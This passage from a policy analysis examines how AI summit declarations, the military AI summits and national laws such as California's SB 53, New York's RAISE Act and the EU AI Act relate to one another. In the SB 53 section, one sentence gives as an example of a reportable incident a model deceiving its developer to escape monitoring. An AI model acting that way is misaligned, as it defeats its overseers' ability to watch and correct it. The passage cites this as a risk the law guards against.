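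But growth in membership cannot be the whole explanation. The G7 wrote a code of conduct on the risks of advanced AI in 2023 and had turned to promoting adoption by 2025, with the same members. At Bletchley, China and the United States both accepted strong language on catastrophic harm, so such language does not require a small group of like-minded governments. The change of government in Washington and the interests of each host probably mattered more than the number of participants. The Bletchley Declaration also describes the danger much more strongly than the New Delhi one, but its commitments are hardly any firmer, so there was little in governments' promises to dilute.

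The other view is that the later summits corrected an unfair agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Their governments worry more about whether AI will work in their languages, whether they can afford it, and what it will do to jobs. Brookings links the shift to the fact that much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears being excluded. techUK's *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026), from a British trade body, stresses that a newly industrialised country led the summit for the first time. Membership did widen, with three African countries endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, seven the Paris statement and twelve the New Delhi declaration. Many participants at Bletchley had already asked for a broader agenda.

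This is a good argument for changing the subject, but not for weak promises. If the New Delhi declaration served developing countries, it should contain commitments they could hold richer governments to, such as an amount of money, a share of computing power or a number of trained officials. It contains none of these, and instead governments recognised the importance of "affordability" and took note of a charter.

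The actual help came from individual governments, acting outside the declaration and for their own reasons. Britain paid for projects in Africa. The United States offered finance, mainly to help countries import American technology, and a new volunteer corps to help them use it. Some of this may be very useful to recipients, but nothing the 92 endorsers agreed entitles them to it, so a donor can withdraw it without breaking a promise.

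The agenda therefore became fairer, but the texts stayed weak, and by New Delhi they were weak on every subject. Coverage of frontier risks declined the most, because governments had at least described those risks clearly at Bletchley and Seoul. Critics can quote a clear description to a government that later ignores the problem, although the description does not make anyone act.

### Geneva, June 2027

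Switzerland will host the next summit at Palexpo in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress "for all", and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The second brings safety back into the official purpose of the series, though the Swiss government has not said whether this includes severe risks from frontier models. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the summit's delegate to help shape its programme and recruit participants. CERN depends on long-term cooperation between governments, so she has more relevant experience than most people the government could have chosen.

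In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) named human and fundamental rights as one focus. Neither of the two priorities published in August 2026 mentions rights, although the organisers say they have left the framework open enough to adapt. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners will be able to propose subjects at a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". If officials settle the text before the leaders arrive, as they did for New Delhi, these events may offer more chance to influence it than the summit itself.

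The Swiss government describes Geneva as the fifth summit "dedicated to AI governance", but the New Delhi declaration avoided the word "governance". The United States may refuse to endorse the closing text, as it did in Paris, if the hosts put the word back. Leaving it out to keep the United States would probably bring another long list of endorsers. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

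## The summits on military AI

The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi dealt with civilian AI. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series on military AI, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the idea came from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament for the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The series has so far produced three non-binding texts.

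| Summit | Governments present | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | About 80 | 57 to just over 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Over 90 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, 4–5 February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources differ on the number of states for the summit in The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while news agencies reported 60 or more. The figure for Seoul is more reliable because it comes from the host (*South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2024).

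Thirty-five governments had endorsed the 2026 declaration by the day the summit closed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and this figure was widely reported. Others joined later. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. The number of endorsers therefore fell by about a quarter from the Seoul summit, rather than by more than 40 per cent as the first reports implied.

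### From a call to a list of measures

In The Hague, governments endorsed a 25-point "call to action", promising appropriate safeguards, human oversight of AI systems and the exchange of good practices. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) said the aim was to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda, and announced a Global Commission of experts to work out what "responsible" should mean.

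The Seoul text, the "Blueprint for Action", has 20 points, which The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces. Most restate principles, for example that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". In two more specific points, governments stressed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons and encouraged "effective legal review procedures", which check whether a weapon is lawful before an army uses it.

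Spain wanted the third summit to turn such principles into practical measures, so the REAIM "Pathways to Action" is more like a checklist for a defence ministry. It covers audit trails, incident reporting, a named official for responsible AI, and training for operators before a system enters service. The wording on legal reviews has changed from "encourage the development of" to "conduct". But endorsers only "invite" states, companies and others to take these measures, several of which begin with "consider" or "encourage". Most would also be hard for outsiders to check, because armies rarely publish their audit trails.

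One subject went the other way. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons at all.

### The American declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American aim of defining irresponsible conduct "in far more granular detail" than the summit had. Under the declaration's ten measures, governments should give each military AI system a well-defined use, test it thoroughly, train the people who operate it and make sure their own defence staff can audit how it was built. They should also take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use within international law.

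*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that the declaration had 47 endorsers by November 2023, and The Blaze later counted 53. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not endorse it.

At a plenary meeting in 2024, this group set up working groups on assurance (checking that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight, which the REAIM summits have not done. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, reports that the Trump administration paused all of this at the start of 2025, after that single plenary. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that the process stopped. Endorsers can still follow the ten measures, but the declaration is inactive as a forum. No government appears to have taken over as coordinator, as Britain did for the network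 of AI safety institutes when American interest in it faded.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear clause in the Seoul text is a good test of whether these summits change military policy, because it is fairly precise and three nuclear powers (the United States, Britain and France) endorsed it.

All three governments already had this policy. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. The Seoul text repeats those words exactly. Each government had also made a similar statement at home or would soon do so. Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. The American Nuclear Posture Review, published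 that October, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop".

So the three governments probably complied with the clause from the first day, though no outsider can inspect their command systems to confirm it. Their policy did not come from the summit. Most of the other endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so they had nothing to change. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the clause was shallow for nearly every government that accepted it.

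It would have been deeper for China, and Just Security names the nuclear wording as the main reason China refused the text of the Seoul summit, which brought together more than 90 governments. Yet when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met two months later, in November 2024, they jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the Seoul wording, "all actions critical to informing" a decision, could extend to the systems that detect incoming missiles or analyse intelligence. China may have objected to that breadth, or it may have preferred to give the assurance directly to the United States, which could give the same assurance in return.

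RSIS finds the clause's disappearance in 2026 unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That can't fully explain it, since three of them had accepted the clause in 2024. But they were willing to accept it only in some settings. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Britain and France, at least, seem to prefer restating their own policy at a summit to having the General Assembly tell them what it should be.

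Legal reviews of weapons also predate the summits. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties, including Britain and France, to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. The United States is not a party, but its directive on autonomous weapons also required legal reviews. The Pentagon first issued that directive in 2012 and revised it three weeks before the Hague summit. The A Coruña text calls for reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", so it adds little for states that were already bound.

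The best evidence that the summits had an effect comes from Britain, but it is weak. In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the British defence ministry published detailed rules for using AI safely and lawfully. Those rules put into practice ethical principles that the ministry had adopted in June 2022, before the first REAIM summit. Grantland and colleagues trace France's current approach to a 2019 armed forces ministry report, which presents compliance with the laws of war as one of the purposes of military AI. The agency France created in 2024 to develop AI for its forces formalised that earlier strategy.

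These countries have large defence ministries and many lawyers. The summits are more likely to have influenced endorsers that had no policy on military AI in 2023 and needed a model to copy. Detecting that influence would require comparing those endorsers' rules before and after the summits. South Korea's account of the Seoul summit does not include this comparison, and neither RSIS nor Just Security makes one.

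### Why fewer governments endorsed the third text

Those involved gave two explanations. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates instead said that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn take the second view in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, arguing that governments unsure of their relations with the great powers a year from now find it hard to endorse principles those powers might oppose.

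Both the specificity of the text and the American administration changed between Seoul and A Coruña, so their effects are hard to separate. Between The Hague and Seoul, the text became more specific under the same American administration, and the number of endorsers stayed at about 60. China left over one clause, but if precision alone drove governments away, some others should have left too.

The United States would probably have refused even a vaguer REAIM text, given its recent positions on military AI. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI whose main practical result was a three-day informal meeting, though it had supported the previous year's resolution. It said the new one risked "creating a global governance regime" over American forces. In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and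 accepted no limit on AI beyond "any lawful use". The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration later in February, but that text is about civilian AI and contains no requests for action.

China's case also counts against the first explanation. The A Coruña text left out the nuclear clause, which was China's main objection in 2024, but China still stayed away. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst who gave as one reason that terms such as "responsible use" are too vague. The analyst also thought the framework could lock in Western states' lead. This is one person's view, not an official statement, but objecting to vague terms is the opposite of objecting to too much detail.

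The American declaration of 2023 contained measures about as specific as those of A Coruña. Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia are on the U.S. State Department's (2023) list of endorsers but not on Spain's. Since these smaller states accepted auditing and legal reviews when the United States asked, it is unlikely that they stayed off Spain's list because its measures were too concrete. All five are members of NATO, and more likely they did not want to endorse a military text that their main protector had rejected, or they gave it less attention without American diplomats asking them to join.

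That account has exceptions. Ukraine, Finland and Romania have at least as much reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and all three endorsed. The ten governments that joined after the summit closed accepted the same text that was offered in A Coruña, so they probably delayed because of time or caution rather than the content.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Downs and colleagues' tariff game has the same structure, which would explain reluctance to accept a text that constrained anyone. It would also imply that the states with the most dangerous neighbours should have been the first to refuse, yet Ukraine, South Korea and Japan all endorsed the text. They may have judged, correctly, that it would not stop them from doing anything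 they had planned.

Afina was close to the negotiations and is surely right about some governments. Still, changed relations with the United States explain more of the fall than the wording does. RSIS also attributes the fall partly to a delay. Spain had planned to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and the series lost some momentum when it was postponed.

### What the organisers count as progress

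South Korea's foreign ministry called the Seoul summit a success and its text a "roadmap" for establishing norms. Later action at the United Nations is better evidence for the organisers' case. Soon after the summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted their resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the second resolution led to a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first of its kind under UN auspices.

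This is a real effect, as the same two governments took the subject from one forum to the other within weeks. It also partly answers the complaint that small groups exclude most of the world. The UN track involves more governments, including Russia, which was absent from A Coruña, and it suits China, which had recommended working through the UN in 2023. But Harjani points out that neither the Geneva meeting nor the UN report it discussed has yet advanced specific points of agreement.

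The claim that the Global Commission influenced the A Coruña text is weaker. HCSS, the Dutch research centre that ran the commission's secretariat, says the text's reference to the commission's report demonstrates its "direct contribution". But governments only took note of the report, and by RSIS's count the text reflects two of its five core recommendations. It leaves out the three that would have required the most of governments: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

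Similar wording in officials' statements is not necessarily a sign of REAIM's influence. In Geneva, the ambassador of India, which has not endorsed the A Coruña text, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. Governments had used almost the same phrase in principles on autonomous weapons that they agreed at the UN in 2019, and REAIM probably borrowed it from there.

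Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027. Harjani would like it to set up working groups that write guidelines on particular problems, instead of making another document its main goal. The idea of working groups comes from the paused American declaration. The groups could, for example, agree on how to test a targeting system. Brekelmans' dilemma applies less to such work than to a promise of restraint, and the work could go ahead without the United States or China.

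## Whether summit commitments reached national law

The summit texts create no legal duties, but a legislature or regulator can make a voluntary promise legally binding. This would be the strongest kind of effect, because a company would then have to keep the promise even when it no longer wanted to. A law on the same subject is not enough to show that a summit caused it. Better evidence would be shared wording, dates that fit, or a legislator who says the idea came from the summit.

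Three American states and the EU now require developers of the most capable models to write safety frameworks, much as companies promised to do in Seoul. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts up to June 2026, including the Seoul pledges. It found four requirements in all of them: write a framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, often in redacted form. South Korea and Japan have also passed AI laws, but these require less of developers.

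| Law | In force | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside checks | Official link to a summit or G7 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Company discloses any it used | None in the statute |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published | Within 72 hours | Company discloses any it used | Sponsor cited the Seoul pledges |
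| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Published | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Annual audit from 2028 | None known |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Sent to the regulator | Within 2 to 15 days | Required, with exceptions | Act mentions "international approaches" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Risk management, with no duty to publish | Company must have a system for handling incidents | None | None known |
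| Japan's AI law | 2025 | None | None | None | Act mentions international norms |

### From company practice to California law

The duty to publish a safety framework is the strongest example of a summit commitment reaching law. It began in 2023 as the practice of a few companies, which chose what to include and could have withdrawn their documents at any time. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The pledge added a common list of contents, a deadline and more companies.

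California's legislature was already considering a stricter version, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

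In their final report, published in June 2025, the experts listed the Seoul pledges and the G7's code among existing transparency commitments and argued that such measures left important gaps. Wiener drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Lawmakers credited the experts with "sound principles for policy" in the statute's opening findings, so the law has a documented, though indirect, link to the Seoul pledges.

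The two texts are close in several places, as a comparison of the Seoul pledge with AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows:

| Subject | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" |
| Thresholds | The point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Used to assess capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
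| Security | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" |
| Outsiders | "how, if at all, external actors" take part | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
| Changing the framework | Explain the change publicly | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| If no safeguard works | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
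| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Similar wording does not prove that California's drafters drew on the Seoul commitments. Companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to protect "unreleased model weights", so the drafters could have taken that phrase from the earlier pledge.

The statute's most important addition is the requirement that large developers "comply with" their own frameworks. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the Seoul pledge, whereas California's justice department expected to need eight more staff to enforce SB 53. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

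SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, and say how far outsiders were involved in them, by the day it releases the model. No such deadline applied in the dispute over Google's late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other duties in SB 53 have no counterpart in the Seoul text. Companies must report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The bill's supporters traced its requirement to manage such internal risks to the experts' report, not to any summit.

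SB 53 left out the most demanding part of the pledge, the promise to hold back a model that no safeguard can make safe enough. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had contained a similar provision. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can change it as long as it publishes the change with reasons. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Many existing frameworks are also vague, which makes them easy to comply with.

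The law covers fewer companies than the pledge did. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the computing threshold, according to CSIS. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Even so, small endorsers of the Seoul pledge such as Magic are probably exempt.

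California would very likely have considered a law like SB 53 without the Seoul summit, since the bill SB 1047 already required written safety protocols before the summit took place. The summit's most likely contribution was to make the duty to publish a safety framework look modest. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of the law, major developers have voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but their reporting is not consistent enough. Nine companies published their first framework after Seoul, so the summit helped to create the practice that legislators described. Supporters of SB 53 told the legislature that the duty was in line with what companies had already promised.

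This argument did not persuade the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups, which still opposed the bill in September 2025. But it may have reassured legislators. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none.

### New York and Illinois

The most direct official reference to a summit comes from New York. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, said the bill largely sought to replicate the promises companies had made to the Biden administration and in Seoul. He said he had seen companies act in ways that "didn't add up to those commitments", and that "We're holding them to even less than what they promised."

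When opponents warned that state laws would hold back American AI, Bores replied that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. His remarks show that the pledge was useful to him, since he could ask companies why they objected to a duty they had already taken on voluntarily. They don't prove that he got the idea from Seoul, because a sponsor facing a hostile industry has good reason to present a bill as something companies have already accepted.

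The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM and Meta, complained to New York's legislative leaders that the required safety protocol "introduces layers of busy work". Both companies had endorsed the Seoul pledge to publish a similar document. The association's more serious complaint was that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might cause. But the pledge already required companies to assess severe risks in advance, so the association was partly arguing against what two of its members had promised.

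Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with its sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, SB 53. The required contents of its transparency reports, listed in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, are nearly the same as in SB 53. New York also adopted California's revenue threshold. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the version the legislature passed to $1 million, the figure given in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The final text therefore draws more on California's law than on the summit that Bores mentioned.

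Newsom had encouraged such copying in his signing statement, where he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Seoul pledge left outside evaluation to each company's judgement, so it cannot explain the audit requirement. Illinois revived an idea from SB 1047, which California's legislators had also added in similar form to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed, and which New York's had dropped from the RAISE Act.

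### Borrowed words in the EU, and looser links in Asia

The clearest borrowing from a G7 or summit text is in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Recital 110 says that "international approaches" have identified several risks from general-purpose models. One is "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" that could affect an entire city, a phrase from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Another is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which comes from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital names neither text, but such distinctive phrases are very unlikely to match by chance.

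This affected the law's wording but probably had little effect on what it requires, because a recital helps courts and officials interpret a statute but imposes no duty itself. The EU had also helped to write the G7 code, so its own officials may have supplied some of the language. It was already changing its draft law to cover generative AI before the Bletchley summit.

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies don't have to endorse the code, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show this another way. Because the code is attached to a binding duty, it puts much more pressure on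 companies than a voluntary text alone would.

The code requires companies to have a safety framework before they put a model on the market, with tiers of risk defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that none of the company's models has yet, and the company must estimate when one will. This considerably develops the idea of thresholds from Seoul. Companies must have outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. Industry groups complained that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted this part of the code, replied that companies should not assess themselves.

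The act required the regulator to consider international approaches when it organised the code, so the Seoul pledges were a natural source. But the drafters could also consult the companies' own frameworks, and the EU would have needed a code to fill in the details of its law even without the Seoul summit.

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it co-hosted the Seoul summit. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they don't have to publish a framework. The act also provides a legal basis for the country's AI safety institute, a type of body that leaders at the summit had promised to support. The timing suggests that the summit had some influence, but legislators had been working on an AI bill since before the Bletchley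 summit, and the act also covers industrial policy and AI used in areas such as health care and hiring.

Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI research and use. It requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms and calls on businesses to cooperate, but contains no fines. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had already built the Hiroshima code into guidelines for businesses in April 2024. These guidelines are also voluntary, and Japan has not made the code's 11 actions legal duties.

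### Britain's promised law

Britain is the strongest evidence that summits do not lead to laws. It hosted the first summit, co-hosted the second and still has no law on developing frontier models. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. After winning, it said in that July's King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Ritchie and colleagues reported a year later that it had not yet done so. Peter Kyle, who had demanded binding rules while in opposition, spent more than a year as technology secretary without introducing a bill.

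In December 2026, the business secretary rejected mandatory testing, one of the main things such a law might have required. His worry about losing access to foreign models is plausible, since Britain, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies and the EU's market power. They still recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, though it would not have to make testing compulsory.

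Summits may even have reduced the pressure for a law. Companies already voluntarily give Britain's institute many models before release, and ministers can cite this as a reason not to risk a confrontation with them. But the government also wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and either aim could have stopped the bill on its own.

### The American measures of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Mythos had reportedly found thousands across major operating systems, according to CSIS. The White House had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but it then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that models might have to be "proven safe" first. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary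 scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models.

The government was stricter with Anthropic. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare thinks the scheme works like a licensing system in practice, although the order says it requires no licence.

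No summit text seems to have shaped either measure. CSIS attributes the change of policy to Mythos, and the dates support this. The White House had rejected global governance of AI in February, but within weeks of Mythos's release it was considering a review of new models. The voluntary scheme does resemble the Bletchley statement on testing, in which governments planned to test models developed in their own countries. It also builds on the work of the American institute, which the Biden administration announced during that summit. The institute may have made testing easier to organise, but concern about cyberattacks was enough reason for the administration to want testing. The export directive denied America's partners access to two models, and the administration does not appear to have seen any summit promise as an obstacle.

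### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

Critics of the summits often want binding agreements instead, and one has already been written. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began work on an AI convention in 2019 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

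As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. They are the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A signatory is not bound by the whole treaty until it ratifies, and only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so at least four more are needed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so it cannot be in force in December 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. The voluntary Seoul pledge produced results much sooner.

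The treaty also has large exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Many tests of unreleased frontier models would therefore be exempt, although companies promised in Seoul to assess risks at this stage.

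Governments can apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the convention's unclear scope, which it considers especially serious because companies play such a large part in developing AI. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, complained more broadly that the obligations are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that enforcing them may be difficult.

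On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the convention would score high only for being binding. Much of it is imprecise, and the parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, without having to submit to a court. Many of its articles require governments to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government with adequate laws can comply by keeping them. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, which it had already adopted three months before the treaty opened for signature.

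The convention could still achieve more than a summit declaration. According to Council of Europe guidance, a conference of the parties will examine how far governments are applying it, and the treaty requires each party to have an independent body to oversee compliance. None of the AI summits created anything similar. The convention may matter most in countries that have few AI rules of their own, but they would first have to ratify it.

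### Other explanations for the laws

Company lobbying explains much of what the American laws contain. Legislators dropped the shutdown mechanism after SB 1047 failed, dropped compulsory outside evaluation in California and New York, and removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. CSIS observes that the stricter proposals failed while the more modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law. The Seoul pledge may have helped both sides, since legislators could present it as the least that companies should do, and companies could argue that a law should not require more than the pledge did.

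The EU's market is a weaker explanation. Companies that sell in Europe often apply its rules elsewhere to avoid running two systems, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. But if the American states had copied the EU's rules, their laws would probably look more like them. The EU's main threshold for risky models is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one, which the states took from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The EU's rules also cover dangers such as large-scale manipulation. They may still have made the state laws easier to obey, because the largest developers needed a framework for Europe anyway.

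CSIS says the texts evolved together. A few companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on most of them. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped to write both the code and the report for California's governor. CSIS's account fits the evidence better than the idea that one summit text produced several laws. The overlap in people also makes the effect of the Seoul summit very hard to isolate, because they could have spread the same ideas without a summit.

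Domestic politics seems to have decided which governments acted. Of the ten national governments and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, only the EU is known to require companies to write and publish a safety framework. Three American states also require this, although they endorsed nothing in Seoul. They had domestic reasons to act, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and California is home to many of the companies.

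China also created legal duties without a summit. Its rules of August 2023, three months before Bletchley, required providers of many public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The rules deal mostly with content, discrimination and individual rights, and much less with catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China add compulsory safety frameworks, citing the European code and the American state laws as models. If Chinese regulators agree, the Seoul summit's idea of safety frameworks could become law in a country that did not endorse the ministers' statement there.

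The state laws may not last. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones with a single national law. Zhang and colleagues say that the president generally cannot override state laws without Congress. CSIS reports that the core of the state laws is influencing a possible federal bill, so Congress might extend the duty to publish a framework to the whole country. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing that duty, American developers would still have to meet EU requirements, but their commitments at home would again be only voluntary.

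## Who is included, who is left out, and what membership brings

The laws of California and the EU affect AI models used all over the world, but most governments had no part in the G7 and summit texts that came before those laws. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body of experts, found that the G7 countries took part in all seven leading non-UN initiatives it examined, while 118 countries took part in none. The seven were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's principles, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

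The advisory body was arguing for a larger UN role, and its choice of initiatives suited that argument. Only G7 and G20 members could join those groups' texts, and the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted. Even so, 118 is a large number, and it would have been hard at the time to find seven other non-UN initiatives that made it small.

The number of countries that have taken part in none of these initiatives has since fallen from 118 of the UN's 193 members to fewer than 100. The Paris and New Delhi texts drew 97 different countries between them, which puts the number below 100 even if those 97 include all 75 countries that had already taken part in something. But most of the newcomers joined through the New Delhi declaration, which requires nothing of them.

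The table shows where six countries stand. In the summit columns, "yes" means the government endorsed the closing text. Seoul had two texts, one for leaders and one for ministers.

| Country | G7 | Friends Group | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Institute network | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Through the G7 | Yes | Both | No | Yes | Yes | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024 |
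| China | No | No | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes | No | Endorsed in 2023 |
| India | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | No | Did not endorse in 2026 |
| Brazil | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes | No | Did not endorse the separate US declaration |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hosts in 2027 |
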